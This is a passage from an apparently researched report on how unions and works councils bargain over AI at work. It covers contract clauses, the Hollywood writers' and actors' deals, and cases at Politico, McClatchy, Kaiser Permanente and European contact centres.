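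The complaint is plausible because under section 87 a program can need an agreement even if nobody intends to monitor anyone with it, so a firm may spend months negotiating over a harmless tool. Genz and colleagues' finding of less digital technology fits this. Belloc and colleagues also found some evidence that workplaces with both monitoring and worker representation introduced fewer processes that were new to the market, which the researchers think could reflect deadlocked negotiations.

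Other evidence suggests that any delay doesn't usually stop adoption. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots. All the companies in the Weizenbaum surveys had councils, and the share using AI regularly still rose from 50% to 62% in a year. But none of these studies measured how long the negotiations took, so a firm might have introduced the same tools sooner without negotiating.

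Time spent negotiating can also prevent mistakes. In the 2025 Weizenbaum survey, 21 companies said they had abandoned an AI application in human resources after a pilot. A firm without a council would not necessarily move faster, either. According to the OECD, managers at German firms that have not adopted algorithmic management cited staff resistance more often than any other reason except cost.

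The BVAU also proposed that an employer could avoid the need for an agreement by making a binding declaration that it won't use a program to monitor staff. That would save a lot of effort for tools such as a translation program. It would work less well for call-centre software, where an update could add a scoring feature that the council might not notice. A council could accept the declaration on condition that the employer reports every such update.

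For a system that will score people, the employer and the council could sign a temporary agreement for a pilot and settle the permanent rules once they have seen the errors it makes. This is harder where relations are already bad. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that companies that don't regularly involve their councils tend to have disputes about the pilots themselves, including how long they should last.

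## What union contracts say about AI

A German works council that objects to call-scoring software can take the employer to a conciliation committee, but unlike a union, it may not call a strike. When a union bargains over the software, the employer needs its signature on a collective agreement. The union can refuse to sign until the terms improve, a power that consultation does not give workers.

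A collective agreement also lets the union enforce what it has won. Suppose an agreement bans dismissals based on software alone, and a call centre dismisses an agent because its software recorded her hanging up on callers. Her union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle it, a neutral arbitrator decides, and can usually order the firm to reinstate her with back pay. In exchange for arbitration, most American contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. A union therefore has the most power over AI when a contract is about to expire, and then depends for years on the terms it negotiated.

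### Eight kinds of clause

A notice clause obliges the employer to tell the union about its use of AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won one in 2026. It requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it sells an unaffiliated firm a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' work (WGA, 2026). The clause sets no deadline, and the duty arises only when the company grants the licence, so the Guild may hear about a deal too late to influence it. A studio that trains its own private model owes no notice under this clause. If a company keeps a licence secret, the Guild has to find out before it can complain, and an arbitrator may struggle to set damages for the missing notice.

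A duty to bargain is stronger because the employer must negotiate before it introduces the tool. *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that Microsoft accepted such a duty for certain AI systems in its contract with workers at ZeniMax, its video game subsidiary. A breach is also easier to remedy, since the employer can withdraw the tool and start again, as the news site Politico did after losing an arbitration over its AI products.

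Other clauses set up regular talks, sometimes through a joint committee. Each company covered by the Writers Guild contract must meet with the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of generative AI. An arbitrator could order a company to attend but not to change its plans. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the Guild may learn things that it can't tell its members.

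Limits on monitoring and automated discipline apply when the employer acts on the data. In the United States, UPS's contract with the Teamsters union bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of GPS data, unless the driver has been dishonest. If UPS breaks this rule, the union can seek the driver's job and lost pay through arbitration. Because of the dishonesty exception, a clause like this might not help the agent with the faulty phone line, whose employer believes she hung up on customers deliberately.

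A human decision-maker clause requires a person to make or review certain decisions. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that the staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT) proposed a clause requiring a person to review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI, but that the institute refused. If an employer broke such a clause when disciplining a worker, an arbitrator could cancel the discipline. The clause would be harder to enforce in hiring, because rejected applicants usually don't belong to the union and can't file a grievance.

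Union contracts more often compensate workers laid off because of technology than ban such layoffs. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the big Las Vegas casinos give workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service. The casino owes the money when it eliminates the job, and the union can claim it in arbitration. It is hard to show that technology eliminated the job when the casino can point to weak demand.

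Actors have negotiated rules for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. Producers generally have to get the performer's consent before using a replica, and pay for its use. Under the 2025 commercials contracts negotiated by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advertisers pay for a replica's performance as if the performer had given it in person, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A performer whose replica is used without consent has a claim for money, but the public may already have seen the replica by then.

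Audit rights would let the union check all of this for itself, but few contracts include them. The nearest example is in SAG-AFTRA's video game contract. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performers' pay, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The employer writes the report, however, and could leave a replica out. Film studios already help fund audits of residuals, the payments that writers and actors receive when their work is shown again. The 2026 changes to the writers' AI terms include nothing comparable.

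### The writers' contracts of 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's unions won their first AI rules by striking. The writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023. Under the settlement, companies can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must disclose when they give a writer AI-generated material. These rules protected writers' pay, because a studio could otherwise have generated a first draft, called it source material and hired a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite. The Guild also kept the ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023).

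The 2026 talks produced a deal within weeks (Fortune, 2026), and 90.38% of the 4,738 members who voted approved it (Writers Guild of America East, *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP*, 2026). The new contract keeps all the 2023 protections. Its main addition on AI is the notice of training licences, after which the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, "if any", so the companies have not committed to paying writers.

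The Guild's largest gain was in health funding rather than AI. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, extra contributions to its health fund will total at least $321 million over four years, and the fund was a key focus of the talks. Writers may have thought the 2023 AI rules were working well enough, or they may have used their bargaining power on health cover. The contract doesn't show which, but its AI terms now last until May 2030.

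### The actors' contracts of 2023 and 2026

The actors' 118-day strike in 2023 produced a contract that required consent for many uses of digital replicas but left several gaps, which SAG-AFTRA narrowed in 2026. The table follows the comparison in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
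|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the producer didn't create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the day performer's rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replica that dubs a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
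| Altering a scene in line with how it was "scripted" | No consent needed, and no rule on which script counts | No consent needed, but only a script the performer had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Wholly synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining to a strict schedule, and a test of "significant additional value" |

Producers also may not use a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This protects the union's bargaining power as well as the individual performer, since a strike would put less pressure on a studio that could keep filming with replicas of the strikers. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations, including arbitration.

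Some of the new rules are weaker than they look. A producer must have a business reason for asking to scan a performer, but doesn't automatically have to disclose that reason. The clause on licensing performances as training data matches the writers' clause, including the words "if any".

The hardest question in the talks was what to do about synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any identifiable person. Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. This was called the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the studios would not accept it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union's contract for commercials, however, requires an advertiser that uses a synthetic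 performer alongside a human one to pay a fixed charge of one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions.

Film and television producers have declared that they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value". They have to show that value in comparison with both a live actor and a digital replica. This rules out some arguments about safety, because a replica can also be used for dangerous scenes. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these may exceed what a human would have earned.

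The two sides didn't define "significant additional value", so how much the rule deters producers depends on how they expect an arbitrator to interpret it. Suppose, for illustration, that a role would pay a human $10,000 and the damages would be $30,000. A producer who sees a one-in-three chance of losing faces an expected cost of $10,000, the same as under the Tilly tax. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is only $3,000, and the producer might take the risk. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay adds to the cost.

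Members approved the contract with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily. It runs until June 2030, so both Hollywood unions have now accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three. Because AI is changing quickly, the longer terms make the clauses that reopen negotiations when a producer tries something new more valuable than the detailed ones.

### How common the clauses are

The largest collection of technology clauses is the UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory, for which Lisa Kresge has gathered provisions from more than 500 union contracts. Kresge told Technically, for *Automation meets arbitration*, that recent agreements increasingly cover particular systems and how employers use them on the job. Many other agreements still refer only to "technology". The inventory includes contracts for nurses, public employees and professional athletes. Because it is a collection of examples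 rather than a representative sample, it shows what unions have negotiated but not how many workers have each protection.

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) draws on an early 2025 YouGov survey that asked 1,634 American union members about six kinds of contract clause on electronic monitoring and automated tools. Of these members, 38% reported at least one clause, and most of those reported only one or two. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how the employer will use the data, at 18%. The right to correct the data was among the rarest, at 12%.

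Another 42% of members didn't know whether their contract had any of these clauses. If their contracts are like those of the members who did know, about two-thirds of union members have at least one clause (38 out of 58). If none of their contracts has one, the share is 38%. Members can also be wrong about their contracts. More than half of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, the opposite of what the spread of AI would suggest. Some may have been thinking of an old clause on technology in general.

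Clauses were most common in finance, information services, construction, transport and the postal service, and least common in education and retail. Some sector samples were very small, with only 23 respondents in finance. Clauses weren't consistently more common in the sectors where American workers report the most monitoring. The survey didn't cover layoffs, replicas, committees or audits, and there seems to be no comparable count of clauses on those subjects. Tsipursky puts the number of NewsGuild contracts with explicit AI terms at 85 to 90, but journalists are a small and unusually worried group.

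Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, as were members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. Both differences remained after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for sector, union and personal characteristics. Preparing to strike may win clauses, but well-organised unions are probably more likely both to prepare for strikes and to tell members what the contract contains.

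Outside the United States, the widest survey of cases is a working paper for the International Labour Organization. Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, sort the cases by what workers are trying to influence:

- *Jobs and skills.* The main American case is SAG-AFTRA.
- *Algorithmic management.* Cases include Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany, the Las Vegas casinos, and a dispute over facial recognition at the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries.
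- *The workers who help to build and run AI.* One case follows a union of content moderators in Kenya.

In the case studies, workers have more influence where employers can't easily escape the agreement, where laws and institutions support collective voice, and where unions organise across different groups of workers. Hollywood meets the first condition unusually well because the big studios bargain together, so a rival can't simply undercut a studio that signs. A call-centre firm that dislikes its union's terms on scoring software may be able to send the calls to a non-union contractor. The researchers chose these cases to learn from them, so the cases can suggest why some agreements succeed but can't show how often unions fail to get one.

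### Why employers refuse, and the British Columbia talks

Phan Nay reports that, according to British Columbia's federation of labour, employers in several industries refused to negotiate AI terms with unions in 2026, saying that nobody knows yet what the technology is and that it is moving too fast. The federation represents unions with 500,000 members.

At BCIT, the union began bargaining in October 2025 with three proposals, which would add AI to the contract's existing language on technological change, set up a joint committee, and require the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review automated decisions on hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, the institute's vice-president for people, replied that the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording, and that the institute already had its own AI council. The union wasn't persuaded, but AI was not its priority,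 so it dropped the proposals rather than delay a settlement. The two sides ratified a contract in May. The province's teachers' union asked to discuss AI with the employer through a committee. Lena Palermo, who represents the union on the labour federation's own AI committee, says the employer refused.

The argument that AI changes too quickly for contracts has some force against detailed rules. A clause banning one program by name could be useless within months, and a badly drafted definition might cover a spelling checker. The argument is much weaker against a duty to give notice or hold meetings, which doesn't depend on what the software can do. Hudson's council could advise on the same questions, but the institute can ignore or abolish it, whereas a committee written into the contract would last as long as the contract.

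The unions' best evidence for AI clauses is that other employers have already signed them. Crystal Braunwarth represents about 10,000 film and theatre workers in a local branch of the stage employees' union IATSE. Their agreement defines terms such as machine learning, requires the employer to consult the union before using an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Much of the wording comes from 2023 contracts, and Braunwarth says it "holds up" but needs revising.

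Employers also argue that choosing equipment is management's right, because the firm bears the loss from a bad choice and a union with a veto could keep an outdated process in use to save jobs. Most of the clauses above don't restrict that choice. If a contract only controls whether workers can lose their jobs over their scores, the employer can still buy any scoring software. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, describes contracts that explicitly leave technology to management while recognising a duty to bargain over its impact.

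### When American law requires bargaining

Under the US National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a private employer whose workers have a union must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but it doesn't have to reach an agreement. The Act doesn't mention software, so whether an employer must bargain over it depends on how it affects people's work.

The duty to bargain is clearest for monitoring. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in its plant because they could lead to discipline. By the same reasoning, a call centre should have to bargain before it uses software scores to decide bonuses or dismissals.

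It is much less clear whether employers must bargain over replacing workers with AI. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before handing its maintenance work to a contractor. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that investing in labour-saving machinery was a matter for management alone. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a firm could close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, but had to bargain over the effects on workers. If a call centre replaces half its agents with a chatbot, the union will argue that this is like hiring a contractor, while the employer will call it an investment in machinery. If the employer is right, the union can negotiate severance pay and transfers but not whether to install the chatbot.

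Even where the duty to bargain applies, an employer can often act alone. It may impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock, or argue that the union gave up its right to bargain by signing a contract that reserves decisions about technology to management. The Board has changed its position on how explicit such wording must be, siding with employers in 2019 and with unions in 2024. The writers' contract therefore states that the AI meetings don't waive any of the Guild's rights under the Act, including its right to request information. If an employer breaks the duty, the Board can order it to reverse the change, bargain and make up lost pay, but can't fine it.

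*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, recommends the PRO Act. The House passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. The bill would fine employers that violate workers' rights, stop them from permanently replacing strikers, and provide mediation and then arbitration when a new union can't get a first contract. A newly unionised call centre could therefore get AI terms that its employer would otherwise have delayed for years. But the versions that the House passed don't list AI among the subjects of bargaining, so the dispute over chatbots and machines would remain.

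The bill would also do little directly for the roughly nine in ten American workers who don't belong to a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, also from November 2026, proposes industry-wide bargaining and public boards that set minimum standards in each industry. A call-centre firm would then have less reason to move its work to a non-union contractor, because the same limits on scoring software could apply there.

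## How AI agreements worked in practice

A clause on AI changes a workplace only if the employer follows it or the union enforces it. Few researchers or reporters have tracked an agreement after it was signed, and many of the accounts come from one of the parties. The important details in each case are therefore which procedure the workers used, what changed in the software or the job, and who reported the change.

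### Grievance arbitration at Politico

Journalists at the American news site Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

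The journalists' union, the PEN Guild, challenged two AI products through grievance arbitration. Live Summaries put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025, gave paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited the journalists' articles.

1. *Grievance.* The PEN Guild filed its first grievances in August 2024.
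2. *Talks.* Managers and union officials failed to settle the complaints.
3. *Hearing.* A neutral arbitrator, whom the two sides usually choose together and pay equally, hears the evidence. The Politico hearing took place in July 2025.
4. *Ruling.* The decision came on 26 November 2025.
5. *Remedy.* The arbitrator orders the employer to put things right or leaves the two sides to work out how. Politico and the union negotiated.

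An arbitrator applies the contract and can't ban a tool just for being bad. The Politico arbitrator had to decide whether the company owed the union notice and bargaining, and whether anyone had overseen the AI output. He found that Politico had given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain, and had published AI summaries and reports without human editing. The summaries contained factual errors that the company left uncorrected, and the reports contained "glaring errors". The union's examples in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* included a claim that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law.

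The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match the accuracy of human work. That finding covers two unedited products from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence of how a newer model with an editor would perform.

Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and that Politico did not plan on being left behind (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). After months of talks, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

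The union gained more from Politico's breach than the clause alone would have given it. The contract doesn't forbid such tools, so Politico could probably have launched both, perhaps with some changes, if it had given notice, bargained and had an editor check the output. After losing the arbitration, it had to negotiate with a union that had a ruling in its favour.

Arbitration was also slow. Fifteen months passed between the first grievances and the ruling, and Politico launched the second product in the meantime. A convention lasts four days, so no ruling could have come in time to stop readers from seeing the convention summaries.

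Most of these details come from the union, which chose what to quote from the ruling. Politico confirmed in a statement that it accepted the decision. Nobody seems to have published a count of errors before and after, or measured whether the tools made more or less work for the journalists. The union's releases put its membership at over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the shutdown. They give no reason for the drop, which may have nothing to do with AI.

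### Bylines at McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and other American newspapers, has a tool called the content scaling agent that uses Anthropic's Claude to rewrite reporters' stories at different lengths and for different audiences. The company's instructions require a person to review each version before publication. Reporters objected most visibly to seeing their names on articles they hadn't written.

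The union contract at the Sacramento Bee already let reporters withhold their byline from a story, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. On 27 March 2026, more than 30 journalists wrote to management that they would withhold their bylines from stories made with the AI tool, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On 1 April the executive editor met the union's leaders and confirmed that the paper would not put reporters' names on such stories. One story from that week was instead labeled "edited by Sacramento Bee staff".

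This took five days and did not need an arbitrator, because the clause left little to argue about. It changed very little, since the Bee kept the tool. One of the union's leaders said that respecting the contract did not answer the staff's wider concerns about AI.

The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania is a rough comparison because it had the same owner and tool but no union. It was an early test site, and at first it gave the AI versions a generic byline. In February 2026 McClatchy started putting reporters' names on them, according to NewsGuild. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* found that a McClatchy paper's disclosure of the tool depended on whether it had a union and what that union had negotiated. The Centre Daily Times told readers that it had produced such stories with AI assistance, but it credited the reporting to named staff.

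A comparison of two newspapers that also differ in size and readership can't prove that the contract made the difference. The contract is still the obvious explanation, because the Bee's editor referred to the same right that the reporters had invoked. In late April, journalists at the Centre Daily Times began discussing a union of their own, perhaps prompted more by the tool than by any union campaign. McClatchy agreed to let an independent party check the signed membership cards.

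Removing a reporter's byline from a story doesn't prevent errors in it. The Bee published an AI version of an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the AI version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that the tool had given them extra work. Politico's contract would have required human oversight of newsgathering tools, but this article had that oversight and still contained an error. A clause that also guaranteed time for the review, or let reporters refuse the rewrite, would have been more useful here.

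In Washington State, staff at McClatchy's papers learned about some of the company's AI tools by seeing the results. Columbia Journalism Review reports that journalists in Tacoma noticed AI-driven tests moving items around their homepage. Lists compiled from their work then appeared, sometimes with details slightly wrong.

By February 2026, McClatchy had agreed in contract talks that AI would not gather news, request public records or impersonate reporters, according to NWPB (2026). The union also wanted people to direct and review all AI-generated content. The company would accept that requirement only for content that "substantially relies" on the work of humans, and the union's representative said it was unclear what that meant. The requirement would presumably cover a news article rewritten by AI, but it might not cover a match report generated from a table of scores, which could then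 be published without human review.

The union, which represents 31 workers at four papers, held a one-day strike on 26 May over alleged unfair labour practices (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). It could not take the disputed wording to grievance arbitration because an arbitrator can enforce only what both sides have signed. So small a union also has limited power over a national chain, which could use the tool to fill pages during a strike.

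### Ontario's hospitals keep their old clause

Hospital workers in Ontario can't legally strike. If their union and the hospitals fail to agree on a contract, an interest arbitration board writes the missing terms. The Politico arbitrator, by contrast, decided whether an employer had broken existing terms.

In an award dated 17 August 2026, a three-member board refused to add an AI clause to the contract of 14,000 technical and therapeutic staff at 57 hospitals. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) had asked that hospitals notify it whenever they expected to use AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board, which was settling about 20 non-wage issues, held that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI.

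The case shows how hard it can be to get even a notice clause from an unwilling employer. The hospitals did not agree to it in bargaining, and the union could not threaten a strike. Interest arbitrators also tend to be cautious, because they generally try to reproduce the deal the parties would have reached in free bargaining and want a good reason to add anything new.

The union can still quote the board in a grievance if a hospital introduces AI without following the technological change article, and the hospital will find it difficult to argue that AI isn't technology. The new clause would have been better for workers, though, if the old one applies only to changes that are already settled or that clearly affect jobs, as such clauses often do. In that case, a hospital that merely expects to buy scheduling software could say nothing until it has chosen the vendor. The contract expires on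 31 March 2027, so OPSEU will soon be able to try again to get the new clause.

Staff at the University of Toronto, who could strike, did a little better that autumn. More than 6,100 of them were close to walking out, mainly over job security, when their union and the university reached a deal. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the deal includes a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises the need to protect employees' data, use human judgement when reviewing employment decisions, offer training and monitor AI's effect on administrative work. It contains no outright protection from AI. One of the union's negotiators called the letter the "first point on the board". The threat of a strike probably helped, but the university may also have agreed because a statement of intent committed it to little.

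### A partnership at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that provides health insurance and care, agreed to involve its unions in AI decisions in general instead of bargaining over one tool at a time. The August 2025 agreement covers about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff represented by the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched the talks and describe them in unusual detail in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*.

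A group of 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone makes demands. For example, a union that demands a committee and a manager who refuses one may both want to avoid buying software that nobody can use.

The main disagreement was about when workers should become involved. Union members wanted a say from the start, when Kaiser defines the problem that a tool should solve. Some managers thought rollout planning was the earliest realistic point. They cited confidential vendor contracts, the specialist knowledge required and the fact that many parts of Kaiser buy technology separately. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to grievances, because nobody could say when a project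 began.

The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that this might not be feasible. The two sides argued about who may overrule the software. Managers noted that licensed clinicians are legally responsible for their decisions anyway. But the unions also represent people without a licence, whose experience may give them equally good reasons to disagree with a recommendation.

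The result has two parts:

- *A national task force.* Five union and five management members, who should include senior leaders, discuss technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. They can raise the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline, and they make recommendations.
- *Unit-based teams.* Kaiser already had more than 3,500 of these groups, in which frontline staff and managers from one department discuss how to improve their work. They will receive training in innovation and suggest uses for AI, and Kaiser will improve the database that tracks their projects.

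Workers therefore gained a regular voice but little new power to make decisions. The task force can't stop a purchase. Under the agreement, employees' input will be part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying problems. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but only "per local practice", and any dispute about this must go through the local contract. Kochan and colleagues themselves say that the opening statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits.

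The unions could probably accept such a soft agreement because an earlier contract protects Kaiser's workers against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. That protection is also why the group spent little time on job losses. An employer that copied the task force without it would be asking workers to suggest uses for AI that might eliminate their jobs.

The rest of the negotiations went badly. The unions held a five-day strike in October 2025, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in California and Hawaii, struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser ended national bargaining and dealt with each local union separately. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5% pay rise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October. The AI agreement survived as an addendum to every local contract. But the national partnership that the task force depends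 on was in such trouble that the two sides had to arrange talks on rebuilding it.

Almost no results have been reported so far. The agreement calls for the task force to start within 120 days of ratification, and the local unions ratified their contracts in the spring of 2026. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported in September that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. Neither account describes a tool that Kaiser has changed, dropped or adopted because of the agreement.

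The MIT Sloan article also says the researchers found that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when reassurance came from union representatives they knew. The report itself says only that union negotiators argued their personal relationships with workers would help overcome fear, and that the managers in the room seemed to accept this. The researchers did not test it on workers. The closest evidence they offer comes from Kaiser's earlier move to electronic medical records, when staff valued and trusted help from union colleagues who had trained on the new system. That evidence concerns help with using a system, not reassurance that it won't be used against workers.

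The claim is still plausible, since people judge an authority partly by its motives and a union representative has less reason than a manager to hide a problem. Kaiser could test it by having managers announce a new tool in some randomly chosen departments and union representatives announce it in others. However, a representative's reassurance is reliable only if she is well informed, and without a list of the AI tools in use, she may be vouching for software she has never heard of.

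Kochan was also involved in the events he studied. Before the talks, he had presented his own model of worker involvement to both sides and suggested that they set up the group. The negotiators later drew on that model when they wrote the agreement. Kaiser and the unions could suggest changes to the report before publication, and the researchers never sat in on management's private meetings. The report is a good source on what people said in the negotiating room, but its praise for the method is less reliable.

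### Limits on monitoring in German and Norwegian contact centres

In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) studied how worker representatives in German and Norwegian contact centres responded to algorithmic management. In both countries, the representatives negotiated limits on how managers could use the technology to monitor and control agents. They relied on data protection law and on rights to take part in decisions about technology.

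The German representatives had the stronger legal position, because an employer can introduce software capable of monitoring staff only if the works council agrees or a conciliation committee overrules it. Norwegian representatives have no such veto, but the Working Environment Act allows an employer to monitor workers only for a good reason and without placing a disproportionate burden on them. The employer must also discuss the monitoring with the workers' elected representatives as early as possible. Norway's unions and employers supplement these rules with national agreements on technology and monitoring.

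Data protection law helps representatives in both countries because the GDPR, which Norway also applies, requires an employer to collect data for a specific purpose and only as much as it needs for that purpose. Suppose a firm wants to analyse recorded calls to improve its training. A representative can ask why it needs the agents' names. If the firm has no good answer, it might agree to see results only for whole teams, which could still show that agents struggle with billing questions. If the firm later wanted to use the same recordings to discipline someone, it would need a new justification, and the representatives would have a new reason to negotiate.

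The Norwegian case suggests that representatives can win limits without a veto, which is relevant to countries without co-determination. But Norway's unions are unusually strong, and employers there know they will have to bargain with them again on other matters. The same right to a discussion could help workers much less in a call centre with few union members. Both cases involve well-represented workers, so they show how such limits come about but not how agents would have fared without them.

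O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) came closer to measuring an effect on workers. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, they used survey data to show that call centre workers were less emotionally exhausted where unions had more influence over performance monitoring. This is one of the few studies to link influence over monitoring to workers' health instead of their opinion of the software.

Union influence could plausibly reduce exhaustion. A union can get a firm to use recordings for coaching instead of punishment, or to give notice of which calls it will score. An agent who knows that one bad call won't cost her the bonus can recover from it before answering the next. But good management could again explain both results, and exhausted workers may think less of what their union has achieved.

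### What the cases leave unmeasured

People hear about a contract clause mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 contracts require notice of new AI tools and 80 employers comply. The unions discover ten of the 20 breaches, take six to arbitration, win four and issue press releases about those four. Someone who reads the news would conclude that employers ignore these clauses and that unions always win, because she wouldn't hear about the 80 employers that complied, the ten undiscovered breaches or the two cases the unions lost.

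The table shows how little anyone measured in the cases above.

| Case | Possible comparison | What the evidence records |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | None | A breach of contract, errors in two products and their withdrawal |
| McClatchy | A non-union paper with the same tool | Whose name appeared on stories, and one published error |
| Ontario hospitals | None | The wording of a contract |
| Kaiser Permanente | None | What negotiators said and signed |
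| German and Norwegian contact centres | None with weak representation | Limits on monitoring |
| Call-centre survey | Unions with more and less influence | Exhaustion, as workers reported it |

None of them tracked pay or workload after an agreement or counted errors with and without one. Some of these numbers would be easy to collect. McClatchy could compare correction rates for AI versions and ordinary stories, and an employer that scores calls could track how many scores it reverses before and after an agreement.

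Kaiser is in the best position to do more evaluation, because it has thousands of similar teams and its task force must assess whether the agreement works. Since it can't train 3,500 teams at once, it could draw lots to decide which half goes first and compare the two halves after six months on overtime, time spent on paperwork, staff turnover and clinical errors. The other half would then get the same training.

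## Acceptance, legitimacy and oversight

A procedure that seems fair can raise workers' acceptance of AI without changing the software's mistakes, their pay or the employer's power. If Kaiser Permanente surveyed its teams after six months, the half that had been trained might trust the company's AI more than the half still waiting for training, but the survey wouldn't show whether that trust was justified.

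### Perceived and warranted legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to decide. Warranted legitimacy means there are good grounds for that belief. For call-scoring software, some of these grounds concern results, such as whether the software scores calls accurately and treats all accents alike. Others concern authority, such as whether call-center agents can contest the rules and whether the people who set the rules are accountable for them.

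A system can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Minecraft players felt that an AI manager treated them as fairly as a human one, even though the AI paid them about 40% less in bonuses. Call-centre agents could also distrust software that scores their calls more accurately than their team leader did.

Surveys usually measure perceived legitimacy. Respondents say whether a procedure was fair, whether they trust the system or, in the hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, whether the employer has the right to decide this way. Even that last answer is an opinion and doesn't establish that the employer has the right. Behaviour is an even worse guide to legitimacy, since people also comply when refusing is too risky.

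Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that companies' compliance with EU technology law doesn't prove that the law has rightful authority over them, because companies such as Meta and Google comply partly to avoid the expense of breaking it. In their view, power is legitimate only if the people subject to it authorise it through institutions in which they can consent, contest or refuse.

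Mei and Broyde are writing about public power, and an employer could reply that its staff authorised its power when they signed their contracts. That is a fairly good answer to an applicant who knew about the scoring and had other offers, but a much weaker one to an agent whose employer adds scoring in her tenth year, because she can refuse only by resigning.

### How a fair procedure can pacify people

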